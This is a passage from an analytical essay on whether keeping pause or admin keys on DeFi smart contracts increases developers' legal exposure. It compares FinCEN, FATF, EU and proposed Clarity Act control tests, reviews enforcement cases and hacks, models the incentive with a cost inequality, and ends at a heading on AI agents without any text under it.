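FinCEN did not explain whether someone can be the "operator" of a contract she cannot control. The team without a key is clearly a software maker with respect to the pools, but it also runs a website whose purpose is to send people to them. The guidance supports arguments on both sides of that point, and Judge Failla held in Storm's case that the criminal statute on money transmitting has no control requirement. A team could therefore meet FinCEN's wallet criteria and still face prosecution under a broader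 reading of the criminal statute.

### The FATF and "sufficient influence"

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering. Its guidance does not bind developers directly, but governments write laws to follow it. Under its standards, businesses that exchange, transfer or safeguard cryptocurrency for other people must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The FATF calls these businesses virtual asset service providers.

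In guidance published in 2021, the FATF accepted that a decentralized application is not itself a service provider, because it is only software. But its creators, owners or operators may be providers if they have "control or sufficient influence" over the arrangement and provide or actively facilitate the service, even if the arrangement looks decentralized. The FATF suggested looking at whether they control users' assets or parts of the protocol, and whether they have a continuing business relationship with users. Regulators may also consider who profits and who can set or change the protocol's parameters.

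The FATF's test covers many more people than FinCEN's wallet criteria, because influence over a service is enough, even without power over the money. A pause key gives the team control over part of the protocol. The key, the website and the fee together would probably make the team a service provider in a country that adopted the FATF's wording.

The team without a key is a harder case. It still profits, and its website gives it a continuing relationship with users, but it has no influence over what the pools do. The FATF did not say what "sufficient" influence must be sufficient to achieve. If the influence must be enough to identify the protocol's customers, the team has enough over people who use its website but none over people who trade with the pools directly.

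### The EU's exclusion for fully decentralized services

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires companies that provide cryptocurrency services to obtain authorisation. Its preamble excludes services that operate "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". Under the same paragraph, the regulation applies to people who perform, provide or control a service, directly or indirectly, even if part of the service is decentralised.

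The word "fully" probably excludes an exchange with a pause key. A team that can halt trading, collects a fee and runs the website would struggle to argue that its exchange has no intermediary. A team without a pause key has a better argument about the pools, but its website might itself be an intermediary if it does more than display information and help users write their own transactions.

Supervisors have not precisely defined the exclusion. In a 2023 consultation, the European Securities and Markets Authority acknowledged that its exact scope was uncertain and favoured assessing each system on its own features. That approach is sensible for a supervisor but not much help to a developer, who has to choose a design before anyone assesses it. The exclusion is also in the regulation's preamble, which guides judges' interpretation but is not binding.

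### A protection for developers who do not control assets

The US Congress has considered writing something close to FinCEN's wallet criteria into law. Under the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, publishing software would not make a "non-controlling" developer a money transmitter. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a version of the bill in January 2026, and Lummis's much larger Clarity Act includes the proposal as a section.

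Under the January version, a developer is non-controlling if she has neither the legal right nor the independent ability to control, initiate or carry out transactions in users' assets without someone else's approval. A team cannot use a pause key to initiate or carry out a trade. It is less clear whether the key lets the team "control" trades, since the team can block all of them. Alongside "initiate" and "carry out", "control" more naturally means directing a transaction, so the proposal would probably protect the team with the pause key, but it would not protect a team that could take the deposits.

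The DeFi Education Fund's *Reacting to the Latest Senate Clarity Act Text* (2026) welcomed the unchanged protection in July's draft. The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) objected to a "blanket exemption" for decentralized finance that would include non-controlling developers. The sheriffs argued that the bill's drafters knew criminals would use these services but were exempting them from anti-money-laundering rules anyway.

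### The Clarity Act's test of control

The Clarity Act also contains a test based on power over a protocol instead of power over users' assets. On 22 July, the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* (2026) announced a draft that merged the work of two Senate committees. Section 10301 of that draft, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, begins by defining a decentralized finance trading protocol broadly, as a system through which several people can make financial transactions under automatic, predetermined rules, without relying on anyone else for custody or control of their assets.

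Such a protocol becomes a "non-decentralized finance trading protocol", in the bill's awkward phrase, if any of these is true:

- A person or coordinated group has the authority "to control or materially alter" the protocol's "functionality, operation, or rules of consensus or agreement".
- The protocol does not operate solely on transparent rules that its source code already contains.
- A person or coordinated group has the authority, through the protocol itself, "to restrict, censor, or prohibit the use" of it.

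A coordinated group here means people who are under common control or have agreed to act in concert. Senate Republicans released a revised text on 10 September. The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) quotes the same words about controlling or altering a protocol.

The pause key meets the last condition almost by definition, because blocking new trades restricts the use of the exchange. The test depends on authority, so the key counts even if the team has never used it. A small power therefore has the same initial effect as a large one. The CFTC similarly considered Opyn's unused power to shut down its protocol, but only as one fact among several.

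If the team holds a full admin key and can take every deposit, traders arguably rely on someone else for control of their assets, so the exchange falls outside the bill's definition of a decentralized finance trading protocol. It cannot be a "non-decentralized" one either, because the bill defines that as a kind of decentralized finance trading protocol. The team would presumably fall under the ordinary rules for exchanges and custodians instead. This result may be reasonable, but it is an unintended effect of the definitions.

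The July draft is much more lenient toward DAOs than the court was toward Ooki DAO. A "decentralized governance system" does not count as a person or coordinated group merely because it operates, even if its members can vote to change the code. Judge Orrick had treated Ooki DAO's power to use its keys as a reason to call it an entity.

To qualify, the system must be transparent and follow rules, and no person or coordinated group may control participation in it. The people who carry out its decisions may have administrative powers, so a multisig whose signers only execute votes should be acceptable. The DAO that governed bZx would have had more trouble qualifying if the users who sued it were right that one developer's stolen key gave access to most of the assets. Regulators would also have had good reason to ask whether Tornado Cash's founders were acting together, because so few other people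 voted in its DAO.

The exception for DAOs also leaves a gap. It prevents a DAO from counting as the person or group with authority, but the protocol can still fail the requirement to operate solely on existing rules. If a DAO votes each month on which tokens an exchange will accept, for example, a lawyer could argue that the exchange meets this requirement because the voting procedure was already in the code, and an opponent could reply that the code didn't include the list of tokens.

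### What would follow from control

Under the July draft, people who met the test would not automatically have to register. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would write rules on how people who control such protocols must comply with existing securities law. Those rules could cover only securities-related activities and would depend on the functions people perform, such as brokerage, clearing or custody. The code would never have to register. Anyone the rules required to register would be subject to anti-money-laundering duties as existing law provides.

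This might require very little of a team that has only a pause key and trades no securities. The Block reports that the September revision would also require protocols under someone's control to register with the CFTC, and that the CFTC and the Treasury would write rules for them. According to an industry source, Democrats wanted this change.

The revision also limited the decentralized finance provisions to "spot and cash" transactions, meaning ordinary purchases rather than derivatives. The team's exchange would be covered if people only swapped tokens there. A leveraged trading protocol like bZx would remain subject to existing derivatives law, so the exception for DAOs would not have helped Ooki DAO much.

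The two kinds of control in the Clarity Act could conflict. A team with a pause key can restrict use of the protocol, so it might have to register and take on anti-money-laundering duties. But it probably cannot control users' assets, which would make it a non-controlling developer. A clause elsewhere in the July draft excludes non-controlling developers from the definition of a "financial institution" in existing law. The clause appears in a passage about websites, so its reach is unclear, but the team's lawyers would cite it.

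### Whether an emergency council can keep a pause

A security council could keep a power to pause under the July draft without bringing its protocol under the rules for controlled ones, but only for cybersecurity emergencies. The conditions are strict:

- The emergency measures are temporary and follow rules that already exist.
- The council uses them only against a specific, documented cybersecurity incident or an imminent threat, and limits their scope and duration to that problem.
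- The council authorises them on the blockchain, through a mechanism it has disclosed to the public.
- No single person can use the power alone.
- A decentralized governance system or similar legal entity publishes the rules well before anyone uses them.

If the council meets these conditions, its emergency measures alone do not make its members a coordinated group. Membership of the council alone is not control either. The council may not use its powers for upgrades, governance decisions or economic changes unrelated to the emergency. The SEC would write more detailed standards. The Block's account of the September revision lists no change to this exception.

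The exchange team could not rely on the exception with one ordinary pause key. It would need a multisig, so that nobody could act alone, and a pause that expires. By default, a pause in the standard OpenZeppelin module lasts until somebody lifts it. The team might also need a DAO or a similar organisation to publish the rules. For three programmers with a small exchange, renouncing the key would be much cheaper.

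Balancer's pause of its newer pools during the November 2025 theft was closer to what the drafters seem to have wanted, because an attack in progress on a protocol's users is a clear example of a cybersecurity incident. Whether the pause would have qualified depends on details such as how the team had documented its rules.

Stopping thieves from laundering money through a protocol is different. When the Lazarus Group sent stolen ether to Tornado Cash, nobody was attacking the mixer, and the pools worked as intended. A council that closed the 100-ether pool could have argued that it was responding to a documented hack elsewhere. The phrase "cybersecurity incident" might cover that, but the measure must be limited to addressing the incident. That makes the argument difficult, because closing the pool would not have repaired anything.

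Court orders create a similar problem. If a judge ordered the council to pause trading in a fraudulent token, the council would be using its power for a reason other than cybersecurity, and the exception has no provision for court orders. It would be perverse if obeying a lawful order turned the exchange into a controlled protocol. The SEC could prevent that through its standards, but it would be better for Congress to settle the point in the statute.

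The exception also depends on the signers' purpose, which code can hardly enforce. A contract can require three signatures and end the pause after 48 hours, but it cannot check whether the signers are responding to a hack or punishing a competitor. Regulators would have to look at the published rules and at how the council behaved. The exception would protect almost nobody if "authority" covered everything the council's keys technically allow, so the term must mean what the council may properly do.

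### Rules for websites and for publishing code

A team that renounced the key would still be subject to rules about its website. Section 10302 of the July draft covers web applications that let people create or send instructions to a protocol. The Treasury would have 360 days to publish guidance for applications of this kind that Americans own or operate. It could recommend checking wallet addresses against sanctions, blocking prohibited transactions and watching for signs of ransomware payments.

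This section fits what people can do better than the test for protocols does, because anyone who runs a website can refuse to send an instruction from it, regardless of who controls the contracts. But the guidance would not extend existing sanctions or money laundering law to anyone new. A determined thief could also use another website, which is much the same reason the Dutch court gave for dismissing Tornado Cash's sanctions filter.

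Section 10308 of the bill would also require digital asset intermediaries to manage the risks of trading through decentralized protocols, including money laundering, fraud and poor security (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2026). A broker that sent its customers' orders to the team's pools would have these duties even if no one could change the pools. The section would therefore reach an immutable contract indirectly, through businesses that use it and have other legal obligations.

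The July draft would also protect people from securities law if all they do is develop or publish a blockchain system. The protection would not cover maintaining a protocol, running its interface or operating a liquidity pool, and the SEC would have to write rules on when those activities are exempt. The list of protected activities omits deploying, although the section defines "deploy" as bringing software onto a blockchain for active use.

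That omission may be an oversight, but it matters for immutable contracts. A programmer who puts her source code on GitHub has published it. When she deploys it at an address, money can start to move, and if the code has no key, she cannot undo the deployment. The CFTC had relied on deployment in its case against ZeroEx, under a different statute.

### The failed vote and what followed

The bill failed its first procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, by 49 to 50, when it needed 60 votes to advance. All Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

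The vote provides little evidence of what senators think of the control test. The Block describes disputes over criminal finance, President Trump's cryptocurrency wealth, and interest-like rewards on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Democrats considered the bill's ethics rules too weak. Lummis said the bill included more than 114 provisions that Democrats had requested, but that did not win their votes.

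No later Senate vote on the bill was known as of early December 2026. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lummis will not be able to do so because she is leaving the Senate that month. In July she said the coming weeks were probably the last real chance for years.

The SEC has proceeded under its existing powers. On 18 August, before the vote, it proposed exempting some cryptocurrency offerings from registration and creating a safe harbor through which securities law could eventually stop applying to some projects, as Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions* reports. Two days after the vote, it issued a separate exemption for trading tokenized stocks, which are blockchain tokens that represent shares. Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*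 reports that certain crypto projects and liquidity providers can support this trading for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen have urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures that they say could weaken investor protection and create loopholes (Ishtiaque, 2026, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*). A later commission could also narrow or repeal what this one has done. Lummis had argued that legislation would protect the industry from this kind of "whiplash".

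The CFTC did not receive the new registration power, which depended on the bill. Its authority over derivatives is the same as when it brought its cases against Ooki DAO and Uniswap Labs, though its current leaders may use that authority differently. The 2019 FinCEN guidance therefore remains more important for developers in the United States than its age and modest legal status suggest.

### One exchange under every test

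The tests give quite different results for the three versions of the exchange. Some of these results are guesses, because no court has applied most of the tests to a key that can only pause trading.

| Test | Full admin key | Pause-only key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's wallet criteria (2019) | Probably a money transmitter | Probably not | Not through control of assets |
| FATF guidance (2021) | Service provider | Probably a service provider | Possible, because of the website and fee |
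| EU crypto-asset regulation (2023) | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear, because of the website |
| Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act (proposed) | Not protected | Probably protected | Protected |
| Clarity Act test for protocols (proposed) | Controlled, or outside the definition altogether | Controlled, unless a qualifying council holds the power | Not controlled |
| Clarity Act guidance for websites (proposed) | Applies | Applies | Applies |

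The rules differ most in how they treat a pause key. FinCEN's criteria and the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act concern power over users' money, and a pause key gives the team almost none. Under the FATF's guidance and the Clarity Act's test for protocols, power over the service is enough for duties to apply. A team that wants to keep the key therefore has to know which kind of control matters in each country where it has users, and an exchange on a public blockchain may have users in dozens.

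Some answers could depend on what the key can do. If the pause also stopped withdrawals, the team could lock everyone's deposits indefinitely, even though it could not spend them. FinCEN's guidance on two-signature wallets suggests that the team still would not have total independent control. But an ordinary depositor who could not withdraw her money would probably think the team controlled it.

If token holders governed the full admin key through a DAO that met the Clarity Act's conditions, the exchange might count as uncontrolled even though all its code could be changed. The team that kept only a pause key would still count as controlling its exchange. This difference makes sense if the worry is that a few people might abuse their power, but less sense if the aim is to find somebody who can carry out a legal duty, because a DAO with a full admin key can do far more than a team with a pause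 key.

### Whether duties should follow control

The best argument for tying legal duties to control is that a duty should fall on somebody who can perform it. If a law required the team without a key to identify everyone who trades with its pools, the team could not obey, because traders can bypass the website. Such a law would in effect ban publishing such contracts. Legislators who want that ban should have to argue for it openly.

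Control also creates some of the danger to users. A team that can replace the code can steal the deposits or lose its key to a thief, and rules on security, audits and disclosure address that risk. The risk disappears when nobody has such a key. Regulators can check whether one exists by reading the contracts, which is usually easier than proving what a developer intended, although a private understanding between the signers of a multisig would not appear in the code. The Clarity Act addresses this by including authority held through an "understanding" or "relationship".

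Croke Fairchild's *The (Non)Decentralized Trading Protocol* (2026) describes another argument, that securities law was written for intermediaries and does not fit a protocol run solely by its code. The law firm thinks the CFTC's Ooki DAO order implicitly supports this view, but that seems to read too much into the order. The CFTC relied on the keys because they existed, and two years later it took action against Uniswap Labs over contracts it described as non-upgradable.

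The main objection is that control is a poor guide to who runs a business. All three versions of the exchange attract the same traders and earn the same fee, so the team profits equally from any criminal use. The sheriffs' complaint has some merit, because a test based on control can exempt people who know what is happening and are paid for it. The rules for websites address part of the complaint, but they do not cover traders who go straight to the pools.

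The team could have written an identity check into the pools before publishing them, so its later inability to comply was at least partly its own choice. A legislature could require certain safeguards before launch. By contrast, the Clarity Act's section on controlled protocols provides that nothing in it prohibits anyone from launching a blockchain system.

A narrower objection to the threshold is that the power to stop new trades during a hack is quite different from the power to rewrite an exchange, and there is no obvious reason why both should lead to the same registration. It is reasonable to ask a team with a pause key to guard it, publish the conditions for using it and respond quickly when someone reports a theft, but the key does not let the team identify traders. The July draft's instruction to match requirements to the functions people perform could support such limited duties,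 but its examples are brokerage, clearing, custody and similar financial work, not pausing trades.

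## Does keeping an off-switch raise legal exposure?

Keeping an off-switch has exposed some developers to claims they would otherwise have avoided. But the founders of Tornado Cash, who are in the worst legal trouble in these cases, had given up their off-switch.

| Case | Power kept | Power given up | Who was pursued | Did the result turn on control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon* | The DAO's power over the relayer registry | All power over the pools | Tornado Cash, by OFAC | Yes |
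| bZeroX settlement | Full admin keys, until August 2021 | None before then | The company and its founders | Partly, through control of the company |
| *Ooki DAO* | Full admin keys, subject to votes | None | The DAO | Largely, except on the broker charge |
| *Sarcuni* | A developer's key to most of the assets | None | Founders and alleged partners | Largely, at a preliminary stage |
| Deridex and Opyn | Power to suspend or shut down trading | None mentioned | The firms | The CFTC cited control but did not need it |
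| ZeroEx and Uniswap Labs | Their websites | The CFTC mentioned no power over the contracts | The firms | No |
| Pertsev | Front end, influence over the DAO | All power over the pools | A founder | No, and giving up power counted against him |
| Storm | Front end, influence over the DAO | All power over the pools | A founder | No, on the count that produced a verdict |
| *Risley* | Website, power to hide tokens on it | Power to change the core contracts | Uniswap Labs, its chief executive and investors | No |
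| Oasis | Power to upgrade | None | The company, as a third party able to help | Almost entirely |
| *Tulip Trading* | Alleged power to change bitcoin's official code | None | The developers | It would have, but the claim was dropped |

Giving up control of the contracts protected the Tornado Cash pools, and therefore their users, but not the founders. Prosecutors and regulators mostly pursued people for running a website, taking fees or knowing about thefts, and a developer can do all of that without holding a key to the contracts.

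The cases are a poor sample for measuring how an off-switch affects legal exposure, because regulators and victims choose whom to pursue. Tornado Cash attracted prosecutors because North Korean thieves used it on a huge scale, and the thieves might have used it just as much if the founders had kept an off-switch.

### What a switch adds to its holder's exposure

After *Van Loon*, an off-switch can make a smart contract subject to blocking by OFAC. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025), two Katten lawyers warn that a DAO may inadvertently bring its contracts within OFAC's reach by making them upgradeable. This risk is probably small for most teams, because OFAC also needs a foreign interest in the contract and a reason to sanction it. A lending service run by three Americans with a pause key would normally involve neither, while a mixer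 governed by token holders abroad might involve both.

Victims can also complain that the holder of a switch failed to use it. On 1 April 2026 thieves stole $295 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Some of the money was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin whose issuer, Circle, can freeze it at any address. The Block's *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction* (2026) reports that Drift investors sued Circle within about two weeks. The complaint, quoted by DL News (2026), alleges that Circle let the thieves use its technology for hours "despite its ability to freeze the assets". Smaller companies did freeze some of the money, leaving the thieves with about $230 million.

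Circle's defenders say it should freeze funds only when a court orders it to. Bloomberg analyst James Seyffart, quoted in ForkLog's *Drift Protocol Investors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Circle* (2026), called that a weak excuse. He argued that a company with the power to freeze funds should freeze hacked ones. If courts adopted that rule, anyone with an off-switch would have to use it within hours, often on poor evidence, and could avoid the duty only by not having one. A court could reasonably require less, such as a prompt response to a credible report.

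Holders can also end up in court for acting. On 18 April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from Kelp, another protocol, and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's core contracts if nine of twelve key holders agree. Three days later, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), the council upgraded a contract so that it could send a transaction from the thieves' address without their private key, moved 30,766 ether (about $71 million) to an address controlled by the Arbitrum DAO, and reversed the upgrade.

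Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea then claimed the ether. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that they argued it was North Korean property because the theft had been publicly attributed to the Lazarus Group. Their lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, used the DAO's forum to announce a restraining notice and three writs of execution. ForkLog reports that the court papers classed the DAO as a general partnership. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* warned that members could face unlimited personal liability if they moved the ether in breach of the notice.

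The DAO wanted to use the ether to compensate Kelp's victims, and in May a judge let it vote on the transfer. The order, as quoted in the Arbitrum Foundation's *[Constitutional] AIP* post, protected anyone who started the transfer, voted on it or took part in it. The restraining notice would still apply to the ether once Aave LLC held it, and the judge did not decide who owned it. If the council had done nothing, the families would have had no reason to serve papers on the DAO, but the thieves would probably have kept the $71 million.

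The risk had become part of the negotiations by the next big theft, of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. The council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. According to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), the proposal to return them requires indemnities for the council's members, so someone else would pay if they were sued. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that the dispute had also reached a court in Abu Dhabi, where the Arbitrum Foundation agreed in principle to a consent order.

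Indemnities make sense here because the people who benefit from the switch take on some of its legal cost. But the council froze the assets a week before Binance posted its proposal, and a council that waits for an indemnity may act too late. An indemnity from a victim may also be of little use against a claim by someone else. Travers Smith point out that investigators may mistakenly trace stolen assets to the address of an innocent person, who could then have a complaint against whoever took the assets from her.

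### How a switch can reduce exposure

A team that can stop its program can reduce some legal costs. If thieves would have taken $100 million and the team stops them at $40 million, the victims have $60 million less to sue over. Stopping a program can also show good faith, which earned Deridex a lower penalty.

This benefit depends on using the switch well. A team that ignores credible reports of a theft is probably worse off with a pause key than without one, because a plaintiff can show exactly when it should have acted. A switch makes a team's legal position depend more on its conduct, which should worry careless teams more than careful ones. But even a careful team may dislike the uncertainty and renounce its key, which takes only one transaction.

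### The incentive as an inequality

Suppose a team reviews each year whether to keep its switch, and considers only its own costs and benefits. It keeps the switch only if

p × L × s × b > E

where

- p is the chance that someone exploits the contract that year;
- L is the loss if nobody stops the exploit;
- s is the share of the loss that the switch would save;
- b is the share of that saving that the team itself gains, for example through its own deposits and future fees;
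- E is the yearly legal cost that the switch adds.

Suppose a hypothetical protocol has a 5% chance each year of a $100 million exploit, and an off-switch would save 60% of that loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year, and the switch would avoid $3 million of it. The team gains only 10% of what the switch saves, or $0.3 million a year, while keeping the switch adds $0.5 million a year in legal costs. The team therefore gives up the switch, and everyone else loses $2.7 million a year in expected savings.

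In this example, the team would keep the switch if b were above one sixth or E were below $0.3 million. A modest change in the law could therefore reverse its decision.

E includes only the legal exposure that keeping the switch adds. It excludes a CFTC fine that a team would face for its website with or without a key. It also excludes most of Storm's legal risk, since the judge in his case held that control was not required. E could even be negative for a team that expects to use its switch well, and such a team should keep the switch regardless of the other numbers. Developers decide based on the exposure they fear, which the cases suggest is often larger than E.

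The value of s depends on speed. If thieves take money at a steady rate for 75 minutes and the signers act after 30, the switch saves 45/75 of it, or 60%. A DAO vote that takes three days saves nothing. In the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon examined closely, fixed groups of key holders contained 38% of the loss on average, while councils with delegated powers contained 54% despite being slower. Differences between the incidents may therefore matter more than speed. If s is 38% instead of 60%, the team's gain in the example falls to $0.19 million.

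Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80% of the losses in exploits where an emergency power could have applied. A switch is therefore worth most in rare disasters. Those are also the cases where b is likely to be smallest, because a team with $2 million cannot lose more than that, however much its users lose.

### What the inequality leaves out

L counts only what the protocol's users lose. A switch can also help people who have never used the protocol, such as the victim of a theft elsewhere whose money passes through it. If a team could freeze laundered funds or obey a court order, the public would gain a benefit that the inequality omits, and the team would normally gain nothing. The example therefore understates the case for keeping a switch.

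Money is also a poor measure of some legal risks. A founder who fears prison may give up a key that would save her users millions, even if a charge is unlikely.

Other omissions favour giving up the switch. Some users distrust any protocol that has one, and a pause interrupts honest people's business. Elem and Talmon include both costs in a model for choosing between emergency designs:

expected cost = C + Σ Pr(h) × (T × D(h) + B)

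Here C is the ongoing loss that distrust causes the protocol, even if nothing goes wrong. For each kind of attack h, Pr(h) is its probability, T is the time needed to contain it, D(h) is the damage per unit of time, and B is the disruption the intervention causes. A designer who minimises this total counts all the damage, whoever suffers it. The team in the inequality counts only its own share, so it may give up a switch that Elem and Talmon's designer would keep. Their model has no separate term for the designer's legal exposure.

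### What lawyers advised and developers built

Lawyers writing since *Van Loon* have been cautious about whether developers should give up their off-switches. The Katten lawyers in Bloomberg Law say the choice between immutable and upgradeable contracts has "lasting legal consequences" and recommend careful analysis. Neither they nor BCLP tell clients to give up their keys. One would expect that advice if legal exposure were driving developers to do so, and a nervous client could easily infer it from what the lawyers wrote. The Katten lawyers also note that Wyoming and Tennessee require the smart contracts of DAOs that register there to "be capable of upgrade or amendment".

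Most contracts were immutable long before the ruling. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that only 3% of 44 million contracts were upgradeable proxies. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 proxies, or 1.8%, had ever been upgraded. We can infer little from these figures about whether programmers chose immutability out of fear of the law, because a contract is immutable unless its programmer does extra work.

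When more is at stake, someone often does have a key. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people used proxies more actively than other contracts, and that proxy use was still growing when the data ended in September 2022. *UPC Sentinel* (2025) cites earlier research that found that a single key or a multisig controlled many upgradeable contracts. Elem and Talmon counted 601 exploits in which an emergency power could in theory have helped, and someone used such a power in 130 of them. Those 130 involved about $58 million each on average, compared with about $4 million for the rest. The difference may arise because large protocols are more likely to keep an off-switch, or because people try harder to intervene when more money is at risk.

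The counts of contracts can't show the effect of *Van Loon* because they stop before the November 2024 ruling. A count of proxies also misses owners who renounce their powers later. A better test would compare protocols launched before and after the ruling, weight them by the money they hold, and check whether American teams gave up their powers more often than foreign ones. It is reasonable to predict that the ruling encourages teams to give up their powers, but so far there is little direct evidence for it.

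### Hacks that a switch limited, and thefts that a key allowed

The November 2025 attack on Balancer is close to a natural experiment because it hit both pausable and unpausable pools. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later all the newer pools that Balancer could pause were frozen. BlockSec reports that the inability to pause the protocol allowed copycat attacks. Legal fear does not seem to explain why the older pools had no switch, since Balancer had designed them to become immutable after a fixed period.

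StakeWise, a protocol whose tokens were among those stolen from Balancer, went further than a pause. Elem and Talmon report that its emergency multisig destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to an address under its DAO's control, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to renounce this power even though it had just worked, probably because users who were glad to see a thief's tokens destroyed also realised that the multisig could destroy theirs.

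An off-switch can also fail to stop a theft. Sonic Labs froze addresses linked to the same attack within two hours, but the thief could still move the tokens by signing a permission for an unfrozen address to use. About 78.5% of the money was lost.

The attack on Drift shows that the best reason to renounce a powerful key is security, not law. The attackers posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. Travers Smith explain that they then obtained what amounted to a signed blank cheque from Drift's Security Council. They used the council's powers to list a worthless token as collateral, remove the limits on withdrawals and take about $285 million in twelve minutes. There was no timelock, so nobody had time to object. Drift described the attack as a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers, according to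 Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

The inequality needs another term for this. Let q be the yearly chance that someone steals the key and takes everything. The team should then keep the key only if

b × (p × L × s − q × L) > E

With the earlier numbers and a q of 2%, the key avoids $3 million in expected losses but adds $2 million in others, for a net benefit of $1 million, of which the team gains $0.1 million. At 3%, the key has no net benefit for users either, so giving it up is the right choice even if keeping it has no legal cost.

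The keys that control a protocol can be used both to steal from it and to stop a theft. In October 2024, attackers used developers' compromised hardware wallets to drain about $50 million from the lending protocol Radiant Capital. Radiant's DAO council paused the protocol on three blockchains and contained the attack in just under two hours.

### Safer switches

A pause-only key keeps much of the benefit and removes most of the danger, because a thief who steals it can halt the service but cannot take the deposits. Drift's attackers could not have listed a token or removed a limit with such a key. In the inequality, q × L falls almost to zero, apart from the cost of malicious pauses. The key's main weakness is that it cannot stop an attack on the withdrawal code unless it can also block withdrawals, which risks trapping everyone's money.

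Developers can reduce that weakness without giving anyone more power by writing a permanent withdrawal limit into the code. If no more than 5% of a $100 million pool could leave each day, other people would have a day to react before a thief could take more than $5 million. Nobody holds a key that can change the limit, so it adds little or nothing to E. In a panic, however, honest depositors would also have to wait to withdraw their money.

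Keys that expire are a compromise between keeping the switch and giving it up. A new contract is usually riskier than one that has survived for years, so p, the yearly chance of an exploit, should fall over time and weaken the case for a switch. But a team that chooses the expiry date alone will probably choose one that is too early, because it won't count its users' savings. In the original example, the team's gain drops below E once p is below 8.3%. If everyone's savings are counted, the switch is worth its legal cost until p falls below about 0.8%.

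Balancer's experience also shows that age is weak evidence of safety, because the flawed contracts had run for years. Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after the code passes set security milestones, such as a formal verification or a long bug bounty without a serious finding. They also suggest that a council should need regular reauthorisation. Reauthorisation seems better, because flawed code can still meet a milestone, and voters can consider how much money is now at risk. But under the CFTC's theory in *Ooki*, voting to renew the power could itself make someone liable.

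### Safe harbours and liability for unstoppable design

Changing the switch mostly affects s and q, while a safe harbour reduces E. In the original example, a law that cut the added legal cost from $0.5 million to $0.25 million would lead the team to keep the switch and so avoid $3 million in expected losses. This works only if the safe harbour is cheap enough to use, and the Clarity Act's exception for emergency councils may be too expensive for a small team.

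A good safe harbour would cover the situations that have got holders into trouble. It would protect a team that pauses in good faith but turns out to be wrong, takes a reasonable time to check a report before acting, or obeys a court. The Arbitrum order gave similar protection to people who voted on the Kelp ether, but the judge granted it after the council had acted, and the next council cannot count on the same treatment. A safe harbour should not excuse carelessness with the key, which the users alleged in *Sarcuni*.

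Private agreements can offer some legal protection. Elem and Talmon mention the Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement, which protects people who intervene in a hack in good faith. But an agreement binds only the people who accept it, and the CFTC and North Korea's creditors are unlikely to accept one.

The opposite approach is to make developers liable for harm whether or not they kept a switch. The Dutch court partly did this when it held Pertsev responsible for a design he could no longer change. How this approach affects the incentive to keep a switch depends on whether liability is based on control or on harm. The table uses the original numbers, in which expected losses are $5 million a year without the switch and $2 million with it.

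| Who pays for users' losses | Team's yearly cost with the switch | Team's yearly cost without it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team bears 10% in either case | $0.2m + $0.5m = $0.7m | $0.5m | Gives up the switch |
| The team bears everything if it has a switch, and 10% if it does not | $2m + $0.5m = $2.5m | $0.5m | Gives up the switch |
| The team bears everything in either case | $2m + $0.5m = $2.5m | $5m | Keeps the switch |

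Basing liability on control strengthens a team's incentive to give up the off-switch, while basing it on harm gives the team a reason to keep one. The team doesn't have to be liable for all of the harm. With these numbers, any share above one sixth is enough, provided the share is the same with and without a switch.

Full liability would also have serious drawbacks. A team that earns $1 million a year cannot accept an expected $5 million in claims, so it would either not launch or launch anonymously and pay nobody. A programmer who publishes code for free and never runs a service would face the same liability as a company that earns fees from the code. Full liability would also push developers to keep powerful keys in cases like Drift's, where the key was the main danger, unless courts also counted thefts through the key as harm.

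A narrower rule seems better. People who run or profit from a protocol could owe a limited share of the losses that would have been prevented by a reasonable safeguard, such as a pause key, a withdrawal limit or a better audit. A team that could show why an immutable design was safer for its users would owe nothing for choosing it. That would be easy to show for some services, such as a pool that only holds deposits and returns them, which may be safest with no key at all. It would be harder to show for a new lending protocol with complicated code and $100 million in deposits.

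## AI agents that no one can switch off

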